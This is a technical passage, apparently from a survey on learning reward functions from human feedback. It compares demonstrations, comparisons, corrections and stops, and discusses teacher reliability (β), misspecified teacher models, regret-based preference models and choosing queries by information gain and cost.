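Comparisons become the more informative kind of feedback when β falls below about 0.48, where the teacher has about a 62% chance of picking the better of two options whose returns differ by 1. Below that point they are only slightly more informative, and neither kind of feedback provides much information. At β = 0.1, the learner would need more than a hundred comparisons to gain one bit.

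The lead also depends on choosing the right pair. The average variance across the six pairs is 0.75, so with a nearly random teacher, a random comparison carries only two thirds as much information as a demonstration. With many trajectories, the same calculation gives about half as much. The crossover therefore applies only to learners that select their queries well.

Ghosal and colleagues built an artificial example to show which environments favour each kind of feedback. In it, the reward might depend on any of several separate issues. For each issue, the teacher can choose one of two extreme options, which are very good or very bad depending on the reward, or one of a larger number of cautious options with milder consequences. Adding cautious options favours comparisons, because an unreliable demonstrator often picks one of them, while a comparison can leave them out. Adding issues favours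 demonstrations, because a learner that doesn't know which issue matters may ask the teacher to compare two equally good options. With only one issue, comparisons are more informative at every level of reliability. With several, which kind is more informative can depend on the teacher's reliability, β, and in the case they plotted, the order switched sharply at a β of around 1.

### When the learner chooses the kind of feedback

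The differences become much larger when the teacher is better at one kind of feedback than another. Suppose that in the rug room, β is 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A demonstration then provides 0.008 bits, while the best comparison provides almost 1. But a learner that assumes β = 1 for both would expect 0.54 bits from the demonstration and 0.47 from the comparison. It would therefore ask for a demonstration and get less than a hundredth of the information the comparison would have provided.

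Ghosal and colleagues tested this on their coloured grids, with β set to 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. At each step, the learner could ask for any kind of feedback and chose the query with the highest expected information gain. The learner used β both to select queries and to interpret answers. To separate these two effects, the researchers ran all four combinations of correct and default values.

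Selecting queries with the correct β made a large difference here because it led the learner to choose comparisons. Interpreting those comparisons with the default β of 1, which was an underestimate, did relatively little harm.

The result was different when they set the true β to 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default β to 10. Demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback, and the default learner already asked mostly for them. But it treated the answers as more reliable than they were, so the correct β mattered more for interpreting feedback than for choosing it. In a third case, the default was again too high for every kind of feedback, but comparisons were the most reliable, and the correct β mattered for both choosing and interpreting feedback.

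These results are evidence against using a fixed order of feedback types, such as the common practice of starting with demonstrations. The better order depends on how reliable the particular teacher is at giving each type.

### Seven people and slippery controls

Ghosal and colleagues then replaced the simulated teacher with seven people, aged 21 to 58. The screen showed how much each colour was worth, and reaching the goal earned a further 250 points. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. For each person and reward, the researchers fitted β to that person's feedback on the other four rewards and then tested the learner on the remaining one, which made 35 tests.

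The experiment was designed to make demonstrations difficult. The agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. A run lasted at most 25 steps, or about four seconds. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed both routes and how many steps each spent on each colour.

| What the learner used | Fitted β against β = 1 | p-value |
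|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Lower regret with fitted β | 0.02 |
| Comparisons only | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Its own choice of the two | Much lower regret with fitted β | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so using the fitted value could only help a little. As in the simulations, the benefit was largest when the learner could choose what to ask for.

The study is good evidence that a mismatch in reliability can matter with real people's mistakes, which needn't follow the Boltzmann formula. The researchers designed the interface to make people worse at demonstrating than at comparing, so the study doesn't show that people are generally worse at it. Everyone also gave all 25 demonstrations before any comparisons, so they had more practice with the rewards by the time they compared routes. The p-values may also be too low if the researchers treated the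 35 tests as independent, because each person contributed five.

Like the simulations, the study used a reward that was a weighted sum of four known colours. People read the reward off the screen, so the experiment measured how well they could act on a given reward, without any uncertainty about what they wanted. Ghosal and colleagues also left out the time and effort each query takes, which could change the choice between two kinds of feedback with similar information gain.

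### Estimating β without calibration

Calibration is difficult outside a laboratory because a person has to act on a reward that isn't their own. Ghosal and colleagues suggested fitting β to feedback on the unknown reward instead, by averaging over the possible rewards. Several recent papers estimate the teacher's reliability and the reward together, though usually for only one kind of feedback.

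*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) gives each demonstrator a separate β and an additional term for mistaken beliefs about the reward. For comparisons, *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a β for each paid online worker without test questions that have known answers. These values range from −1 for a worker who favours the worse option, through 0 for random clicking, to 1. The method did better than the alternatives it was tested against, especially when many workers were unreliable.

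The main difficulty is that doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Shejole and colleagues deal with this by fixing the spread of the rewards. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability depend on facts about the annotator, such as age, and fix one part of that relationship in advance. The arbitrary scale doesn't affect the choice between kinds of feedback, because information gain also depends only on β multiplied by the reward. But a learner must estimate that product separately for demonstrations and comparisons, and it can't do this just by estimating how reliable different workers are on comparisons.

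A teacher's reliability can also vary from one answer to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate how likely a person's choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lower β for that comparison if the likelihood is high. They tested this on data in which the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one. The resulting language model chose unbiased answers more often than one trained without the adjustment. The method still relies on a form of calibration, because they needed examples with known correct answers to tune it.

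Two other papers give each feature of the reward its own β. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a low value means the demonstrator paid little attention to a feature, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop. From demonstrations alone, the robot can't tell whether the demonstrator paid little attention to the laptop or doesn't care about it. The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. It then gives those features different β values in the old and new demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) extends the idea to comparisons, where setting a feature's β to zero removes that feature from the formula for that question. In both papers the program assigns these values instead of fitting them to calibration data.

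Some methods that combine several kinds of feedback allow for differences in reliability without measuring them in people. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate probability formula for each kind. For stops, the teacher becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's mistakes accumulate, and a parameter other than β sets how forgiving the teacher is. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) uses a formula that allows a different β for each piece of feedback, but Brown, Ek and Mullins say that pieces with the same type and source should share one. In their experiments, the simulated teacher answers comparisons with β = 1 and takes its demonstrations from an agent trained on the true reward, so they built in the difference in reliability between the two.

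## When the learner has the wrong model of the teacher

Fitting β corrects the noise level in the Boltzmann formula, but the formula can also have the wrong form. The learner has to assume which options the teacher was choosing among and what made one better than another. A well-fitted β only partly makes up for a mistake in either assumption. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that knew the type of a teacher's bias but was wrong about its strength often did much better than one that assumed ordinary Boltzmann errors. Even a learner that modelled the wrong type of short-sightedness did better than one that modelled no short-sightedness.

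### Options the teacher never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they only noticed the one with flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will conclude that they like paying more for fewer peanuts.

One classification sorts a learner's mistakes about the teacher's options by how the assumed choice set overlaps with the actual one, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the teacher. It leaves out cases where the teacher does something the learner thought impossible, because the learner can then detect the mistake and fall back on a safe policy.

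| Class | Options the learner assumes | Was the best option open to the teacher? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the real ones and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones and some extra | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the real ones and some extra | No | 2.059 |

The figures come from four 20×20 grids with lava, where the learner knew the value of the goal but not the weights on lava and on each time step. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six pairs of choice sets per grid. A simulated teacher demonstrated the best route in its own set, and the learner interpreted that route once with the correct set and once with the wrong one. Regret here is the return lost by using the wrong set, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

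The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistakes often did no harm. The high average for B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret. The worst of its 24 trials had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that B3 can go badly wrong than that it usually does.

Swapping the two sets turns A1 into A2 and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its swap and the teacher would give the same feedback from either set. Real mistakes may not be so balanced. In a fifth grid, the researchers simulated a teacher who considered only routes ending at the goal, as a person might on hearing the word "goal". The learner also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The teacher's best option was a long route through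 some lava, and the learner misread this choice, which led to a regret of 0.666.

The rug room can show why B3 is the most dangerous class. The true weights are still −1 for each rug cell, −1 for dirt and 2 for the goal. Suppose the teacher hasn't noticed the clear floor around the rug and sees only two ways to the goal. The short crossing covers two rug cells and leaves one patch of dirt, for a return of −1. The long crossing has twice as much of both and returns −4. The teacher takes the short crossing. The learner is deciding between the true reward and an opposite one, in which rug and dirt are each worth +1, and starts with 50% on each. With β = 1, its belief depends on the options it assumes:

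| Options the learner assumes | Class | Belief in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both crossings | Correct | 95% |
| Both crossings and the way around | B2 | 50% |
| The short crossing and the way around | B3 | 5% |

Taking the short crossing over the rug is a bad mistake under the true reward if the teacher could have gone around, and an equally bad mistake under the opposite reward if the teacher could have taken the long crossing. If the learner considers both alternatives, these mistakes cancel out. If it leaves out the long crossing, the teacher's choice is the worst available under the true reward and the best under the opposite one. In B2, the learner's set of options includes everything the teacher turned down, so it normally contains something worse than the teacher's choice, but in B3 it may not.

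### Too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less so. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a small one. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright, but can't avoid spilling at least 75%. If the robot assumes the person could have kept the cup level, it will conclude that they want to spill coffee. If it instead compares the demonstration only with clumsier or simpler motions, most of which spill more, it will conclude that they want the cup upright.

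The proofs assume an error-free teacher. If the learner's model leaves out options the teacher had, the learner has fewer inequalities to constrain the reward, so it stays less certain than it should be and in the worst case learns nothing. But it never rules out the true reward, because the best of the teacher's options is also the best of any smaller set that contains it. If the model includes options the teacher didn't have, the learner can rule out the true reward, because one of those options may be better than anything the teacher could do.

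Freedman and colleagues found the opposite effect on confidence in their experiments. Learners that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, and those that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. The proofs don't apply to these experiments because the learner's model allowed for mistakes by the teacher. In the rug example, adding the way around lowered the learner's confidence from 95% to 50%, because the teacher's choice then looked like a mistake under both rewards. A learner that assumed the teacher made no mistakes would have had to reject both rewards.

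Which advice is better depends on the teacher. Assuming extra options does little harm if the teacher could have shown the best behaviour and chose to, but it does harm if a joystick prevented them from showing it or they overlooked it. The robot can't easily learn what the teacher is capable of by waiting for more demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a teacher with β = 5 has only two options, with rewards of 0 and 1, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations.

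### Total reward or regret

Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because the teacher sees both options. But the learner still has to guess the standard by which the teacher judges them. Most methods assume that people prefer the fragment of behaviour with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Bradley Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people judge a fragment by its regret, the return that its moves throw away. If V is the best return achievable from a given cell, and every move succeeds, then

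regret = V(start) − (total reward + V(end))

Earlier sections used regret to score a learned reward. Here it scores a piece of behaviour, with the true reward as the standard.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a 10×10 grid in which a van makes a delivery. Moving onto ordinary road gives a reward of −1, and moving onto brick gives −2. A coin adds 1 and stays in place, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination gives 50, while hitting a sheep gives −50 and ends the run. Suppose the van is five moves from the destination, with a coin in the next cell in the opposite direction. The best return from there is 46. Starting from this position, one fragment moves three cells towards the destination, and the other goes to the coin, back, and to the coin again.

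| Fragment | Total reward | Best return from its last cell | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | 49 | 0 |
| Back and forth over the coin | −1 | 45 | 2 |

At β = 1, a teacher who follows total reward prefers the coin fragment 88% of the time, while a teacher who follows regret prefers the other fragment 88% of the time. The two teachers favor opposite fragments at every positive β.

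The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They learned the rewards as sums of money, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move fragments. Knox and colleagues discarded data from people who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, leaving 1,812 answers from 50 of the 143 participants.

They scored each model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. Random guessing scores 0.69, the total reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 56% per answer. The regret model described people better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because people could answer that two fragments were equally good, and every model loses at least 0.69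 on such an answer.

Knox and colleagues also let the data decide how much weight people gave to each part of the regret formula:

| | Value of the start | Total reward | Value of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-reward model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People cared nearly as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but they only half accounted for where it had started. This mixture had a loss of 0.55, so regret is the better of the two approximations, but not exactly the rule people followed.

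The choice of model also affected the learned rewards. With all the answers, both models led to near-optimal driving. When Knox and colleagues split the answers into sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

On the first 1,437 answers, the learner that assumed total reward scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, while the learner that assumed regret scored 0.999. Adding the same amount to the reward of every move doesn't change which of two equally long fragments has the higher total, so under the total-reward model the answers don't determine whether a move costs or earns money. If the learned reward pays the van for each move, driving forever can earn more than arriving. The problem disappeared when the researchers added pairs in which one fragment ended early. Since the ambiguity also ruins learning from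 a simulated teacher who follows total reward, the −12.7 is weak evidence about how people judge.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what a learner ends up with if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. The numbers it learns then measure how much worse each move is than the best move available. In the example, a step towards the destination would get 0 instead of −1, and a step onto the coin would get −1 instead of 0. When every move succeeds, these numbers equal the true reward plus potential shaping, with V as the potential. The best route stays the same, but the numbers no longer show what a coin or a move is worth.

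### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's answers to fit the model. They again taught participants the rewards of the delivery task. When the screen showed each fragment's total reward or its regret, people's answers followed the quantity they saw more closely. The same happened when the researchers taught groups of ten participants to calculate one of the two quantities.

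Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards total reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but the change wasn't significant. With nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Training people in one grid task and then having them judge paths in another was harder. People trained to use total reward still used it in the second task, but people trained to use regret did not, perhaps because they were tired, since they reported more trouble concentrating. Even so, the regret model fitted untrained people better than the total-reward model fitted people trained to follow it. This supports the earlier finding with new participants, although still in small grids with rewards the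 researchers had taught them.

A closer fit didn't always produce a better reward. In the original task, people trained on total reward gave answers that fit the total-reward model much better than the control group's did, yet the reward learned from their answers did worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that total-reward answers can carry little information about the reward, the same weakness that caused the −12.7.

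### Praise depends on what the agent did before

Regret compares a move with the best one available. People who rate an agent as it learns may instead compare it with what the agent was already doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow cell without stepping on green ones. Participants rated every step from −50 to 50, on a slider that ran from punishment to praise and treats. In the first two runs, the dog either walked through the green cells, took a detour around them, or took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the ratings of its first step:

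| The dog's earlier route | What the detour amounted to | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green cells | An improvement | 9.8 |
| The detour | No change | −18.3 |
| The shortest permitted route | A decline | −10.8 |

A learner that treats these ratings as rewards would conclude that the step is good if the ratings come from the first group and bad if they come from either of the others.

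MacGlashan and colleagues explain the pattern with the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the value of the agent's current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent usually takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 5. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −5. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage function therefore praises the middle action while it is an improvement and punishes it later.

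The ratings fit the formula only partly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of about zero, so its rating should be near zero. The dog that had known the shortest route should get the lowest rating. Instead, the dog that repeated its detour got the lowest average, although the difference between the two wasn't significant. People may have been punishing a lack of progress. The experiment is strong evidence that earlier behaviour affects ratings, but weaker evidence for this formula.

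MacGlashan and colleagues used the idea in an algorithm, COACH, which taught a wheeled robot five behaviours. Each rating adjusts the robot's policy directly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still cites this work as showing that people judge improvement relative to the learner's current behaviour. But COACH doesn't produce a reward function that could be reused on a held-out map. Stops could also depend on the learner's current behaviour if people tolerate from a beginner what they would interrupt in an expert.

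### How far a small error can spread

No model of a teacher will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved that it may not. The paper measures the model's error by the KL divergence between the teacher's real and assumed behaviour, which is zero if the two are identical. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a teacher who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, yet the learned reward is off by more than 70% of the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards.

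The proof constructs a teacher who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except at the actions that appear in the data. Those actions are such a small part of the possible ones that the overall difference stays tiny. Hong and colleagues consider such a teacher unlikely in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover gridworlds, which have so few actions that changing the teacher's behavior at some of them would make a larger overall difference.

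Their second theorem is more encouraging:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The constant c measures how sharply the teacher's behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. The theorem requires, roughly, that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward weight rises, it never becomes more likely again as the weight rises further. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task that violates it.

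They tested the relationship on three grids where the agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal of unknown value. Simulated teachers either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. When the learner's model diverged only slightly from the teacher, the error in the goal's estimated value was also small. They then had ten people play a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the landing site improved as its model came closer to this program.

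Each test had one unknown number and was scored by the distance between rewards, which can be a poor guide to regret. The results also apply only when the learner's model of the teacher is nearly right, and a wrong choice set can be a large error. In the rug example, the learner that added the way around to the choice set had a divergence of about 3 nats under the true reward. The divergence was infinite for the learner that also left out the long crossing, because that learner gave zero probability to a route the teacher would take 5% of the time.

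### Simulated teachers that share the learner's assumptions

These errors cannot occur in most toy comparisons of feedback, because the simulated teacher follows the model the learner assumes, as in Larian and colleagues' experiments. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates annotators on a gridworld who choose between trajectories by applying the Boltzmann formula to total reward, the standard assumption in learning from comparisons.

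Researchers make these programs fallible, but usually without changing the form of the model. Baur and colleagues tested a learner that assumed β = 5 on comparisons generated with β = 0.01, and varied how readily the teacher pressed stop. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a standard set of flawed teachers, who answer randomly, weight later steps more heavily, flip some answers by mistake, skip questions or call close pairs equal. In the original set, all of these flaws modify a judgement based on total reward. In the delivery example, such a teacher would prefer the drive towards the destination only by accident.

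When a simulated teacher behaves exactly as the learner assumes, the simulation gives a useful best case for how much each kind of feedback could reveal. But the risk of misunderstanding the teacher differs between kinds of feedback. The learner has to guess which alternatives the teacher was choosing from when it learns from demonstrations, and what standard people use to judge fragments when it learns from comparisons of them. A ranking based on these simulations leaves out both risks, so it could change with human teachers even if they were as reliable as the simulated ones.

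One remedy is to generate feedback with one model and learn from it with another. Knox and colleagues did this on 100 random delivery maps. Each learner did best with answers from its own model. With answers from the other model, the learner that assumed total reward did better than the one that assumed regret. This doesn't worry them, since people don't seem to answer by total reward, but it means that the model closer to how people answer is also more sensitive to deviations from it.

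Another remedy is to choose questions for which the models predict the same answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* has its simulated teacher compare whole trajectories instead of fragments. If two whole trajectories begin in the same cell and every move succeeds, comparing them by total reward or by regret always gives the same preference. However, these comparisons give the learner less information about which moves made a trajectory better.

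Tests with people are rarer. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one method on seven simulated robot datasets, first with a program's answers and then with people's. The average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5, but the score on one walking task fell from 108.1 to 90.8. This shows that a method can keep most of its average score when people replace the program, but not whether a ranking of several methods would stay the same.

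*CRED* did compare methods using feedback from people. Its 25 participants each answered six comparisons per task. On a tabletop task, the rewards learned by its method had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, against 0.75 and 0.51 for two alternatives. The experimenters could compute these correlations because they had told participants what to value. Participants in the delivery studies were also told what to value. But such instructions make participants more like a simulated teacher, who always knows exactly what the reward is.

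## Choosing and combining feedback types

Combining several kinds of feedback can supply some of the information that each kind lacks, but the learner must then choose what to request next and how much weight to give each answer.

### Multiplying the evidence

When a learner multiplies the probabilities of different kinds of answer, as Jeon and colleagues propose, each answer keeps its own choice set, grounding and β:

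P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π [exp(βᵢ·r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ·r(ψᵢ(c)))]

In the rug room, with eight candidate rewards and β = 1, one demonstration of route A raised the learner's belief in the true reward to 44%. If the teacher then picks A over B in a comparison, the demonstration and the comparison together have a probability of 0.61 × 0.88 = 0.54 under the true reward. Under the closest rival, which differs only in treating dirt as good, the probability is 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22. Dividing 0.54 by the total over all eight candidates gives a belief of 55% in the true reward. This comparison can't distinguish the two rewards because both penalise the rug. Comparing A with C instead, which tests for dirt, would have raised the belief to 57%.

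Jeon and colleagues also combined feedback in a case study with a robot arm, which had to move efficiently while keeping its distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 candidate rewards. A hand-written reward that worked in two training scenes ruled out many of them, but some of the remaining candidates brought the arm too close to the person or the table in two other scenes. One improved trajectory and one comparison then ruled out every candidate that led to bad behavior in any of the four scenes. The researchers chose this sequence and used a single hidden reward, so the study doesn't show how often such a short sequence is enough.

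### Picking the next question

Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the next kind of feedback by expected information gain, which Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write in a form that is easy to interpret:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r)

H is entropy in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the teacher's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward, because the teacher makes errors. A good question is therefore easy for the teacher to answer, but its answer is hard for the learner to predict.

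Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether a person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would split the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the difference. Asking about two clearly different speeds gives the learner a more reliable answer.

Many earlier methods used volume removal, which picks the question expected to remove the most probability from the candidate rewards. Bıyık and colleagues proved that when the teacher can make mistakes, showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score under this rule. Each answer has a 50% chance under every reward, so the update halves every candidate's probability before normalization. But the candidates' relative probabilities don't change, so the information gain is 0 bits.

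### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues compared three learners on 25×25 grids, each with ten pairs of start and goal cells. One learner could ask only for demonstrations, another only for comparisons, and the third could choose between them in each of the ten rounds.

The learner used volume removal. Because the simulated teacher never erred, comparing identical trajectories would rule out no candidates, so the problem of identical trajectories did not arise. The learner judged a demonstration by the number of candidates it would leave on average, but a comparison by the number it would leave in the worst case. This slightly favoured demonstrations, because a comparison that splits the candidates 70 to 30 leaves 70% in the worst case but only 58% on average.

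Demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly and then stopped helping much. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed it down further. The learner using both ended with less regret on the test grids than the one using demonstrations alone, and reached that level in fewer rounds than the one using comparisons alone. Demonstrations were the better choice early and comparisons later, which matches the order some earlier researchers had fixed by hand.

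In the rug room, a perfect teacher who has demonstrated A will demonstrate it again from the same start, so a second demonstration provides 0 bits. Asking the teacher to compare C with D tests whether the goal reward is larger than the dirt penalty. Both answers are equally likely under the remaining weights, so this comparison provides 1 bit.

However, the switch depends heavily on the teacher making no errors. With β = 1 and the eight candidate rewards, a second demonstration from the same start would provide 0.63 bits after the first, while the best comparison would provide 0.35. Repetition helps because the first demonstration might have been a mistake. At much lower β, comparisons can be better from the beginning, as Ghosal and colleagues found. The experiment is good evidence that the best kind of feedback changes as the learner's uncertainty shrinks, but when to switch depends on the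 teacher.

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, found a similar order with four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no ratings of one trajectory. In three simulated tasks (controlling a dynamical system, landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings), the learner usually asked for one demonstration and then for comparisons. In a fourth, which didn't allow demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. One demonstration was usually enough partly because the learner assumed a highly reliable teacher (β = 20) and the simulated teacher chose the best option it could find.

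On average, this learner did better than a method that always collected three demonstrations before asking for comparisons. The advantage was clearest when every query had to begin from the same state, which made further demonstrations nearly identical. But the fixed method chose its comparisons by volume removal, so some of its disadvantage may have come from worse questions rather than the order in which it collected feedback.

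Bıyık and colleagues have a theorem that supports collecting demonstrations first. It applies to demonstrations that a person will give anyway and whose content the learner can't influence. These carry the same information whenever they arrive, but a learner that already has them can choose better questions. The argument is sound if the learner asks only one question. For several questions, the proof also assumes that a learner with the demonstrations, choosing the best question at each step, gains at least as much information in total as it would from the questions it would have chosen without them. This isn't guaranteed. The theorem doesn't address whether to request a demonstration instead of a comparison.

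The best order can also depend on the task. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) simulated robots learning to avoid side effects such as breaking vases. The feedback included corrections and demonstrated safe actions, and the robot compared each demonstrated action with the one it had planned. In a box-pushing task, the robot incurred lower penalties with few queries if the demonstrated actions came before the corrections. In the vase task, where some damage was unavoidable, the opposite order worked better. Their method therefore chooses the format as it goes, based on the information gained so far, the effort each format requires and the chance that the person will respond. It did at least as well as the alternatives they tested, although it assumed that the person's answers were accurate.

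### The cost of asking

Choosing feedback by information gain alone ignores how long it takes to give, even if a demonstration takes ten minutes and a comparison takes ten seconds. A reviewer of the paper by Jeon and colleagues objected that their framework did not account for the effort of giving feedback, and pointed out that this effort varies by task. For example, driving is easier to demonstrate than to judge, but the reverse is true of flying a helicopter. A second reviewer asked for the final version to address the issue. The paper now notes that the framework can easily include effort, but its experiments count every query equally.

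Bıyık and colleagues score each question by its information gain minus a penalty for asking it. The learner stops asking once even the best question scores below zero. The penalty is hard to set because someone must decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

Fitzgerald and colleagues avoid that conversion by dividing information gain by the logarithm of the cost. They set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no rating. With these costs, their learner asked for many more yes-or-no ratings. The logarithm narrows the differences between the costs. A demonstration costs four times as much as a rating, but its information gain is divided by a number only 1.9 times as large.

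The choice of formula can change which type of feedback scores higher. In the rug room, with a perfect teacher, a demonstration provides about 1.66 bits and the best comparison provides 1 bit. Dividing by the logarithms of their costs, 20 and 10, gives 0.55 and 0.43, so the demonstration scores higher. Dividing by the costs themselves gives 0.08 and 0.10, so the comparison scores higher.

The effort of giving feedback may also change during a session. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people may become less reliable as they tire, which is another reason to reconsider the kind of feedback partway through.

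### When the teacher chooses the kind of feedback

So far, the learner has decided which type of feedback to ask for. If the teacher can choose instead, that choice, which Jeon and colleagues call meta-choice, is also evidence about the reward. For example, a person who switches a robot off instead of correcting it probably thought that none of the available corrections was good enough.

Their model has two stages. The teacher first chooses a kind of feedback, and is more likely to choose one that leads to high reward:

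P(kind i | r) = exp(β₀·Vᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀·Vⱼ)

Vᵢ is the average return of the trajectories the teacher would produce with that kind of feedback. The coefficient β₀ measures how well the teacher chooses between kinds. After choosing a kind, the teacher picks a specific option using the usual Boltzmann formula with a separate β.

For example, suppose a robot is about to cross three lava cells to reach a goal with a reward of 2. The teacher can halt it or push it onto one of two better routes. The learner assigns equal probability to penalties of 0.5 and 3 for each lava cell.

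| Outcome | Return if lava costs 0.5 | Return if lava costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot continues across three lava cells | 0.5 | −7 |
| Correction to a route with two | 1 | −4 |
| Correction to a route with one | 1.5 | −1 |
| Robot stops before the lava | 0 | 0 |

The teacher stops the robot. With β = 1, a learner that compares stopping only with continuing gives the higher lava penalty a probability of 73%. A learner that also considers the corrections the teacher didn't use, with β₀ = 1, gives it 88%, because a teacher who thought the lava penalty was low would probably have redirected the robot.

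Jeon and colleagues tested this on a grid with lava, where the simulated teacher could correct the robot or switch it off. In one of the two layouts, every correction went through lava, so switching off was best, and in the other a correction was best. The learner that accounted for meta-choice, the teacher's choice of which feedback to give, learned more in both layouts. Its advantage, measured by regret on held-out maps, grew as the teacher chose more carefully between the two kinds of feedback.

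They then gave the learner the wrong β₀. This changed the learner's beliefs very little if the teacher was even moderately good at using the reward to choose a kind of feedback. But if the teacher chose at random and the learner assumed otherwise, regret was high. People may also choose a kind of feedback because it is easy. Pressing a button takes less effort than pushing a heavy arm, so a learner that ignores effort could overestimate how bad the alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding effort to the model but didn't test this.

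### Four kinds of feedback in one model

Exact multiplication is practical only when the learner can list the candidate rewards. Baur and colleagues developed MAVRL to do something similar with neural networks. MAVRL learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, but Baur and colleagues did not test it with corrections.

MAVRL models comparisons using the Boltzmann formula with two options. It treats each move in a demonstration as a separate choice, where the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally.

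A rating is a score from 1 to K for a trajectory. The model places cutpoints ψ along the scale of returns, and the probability of rating k is

P(k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

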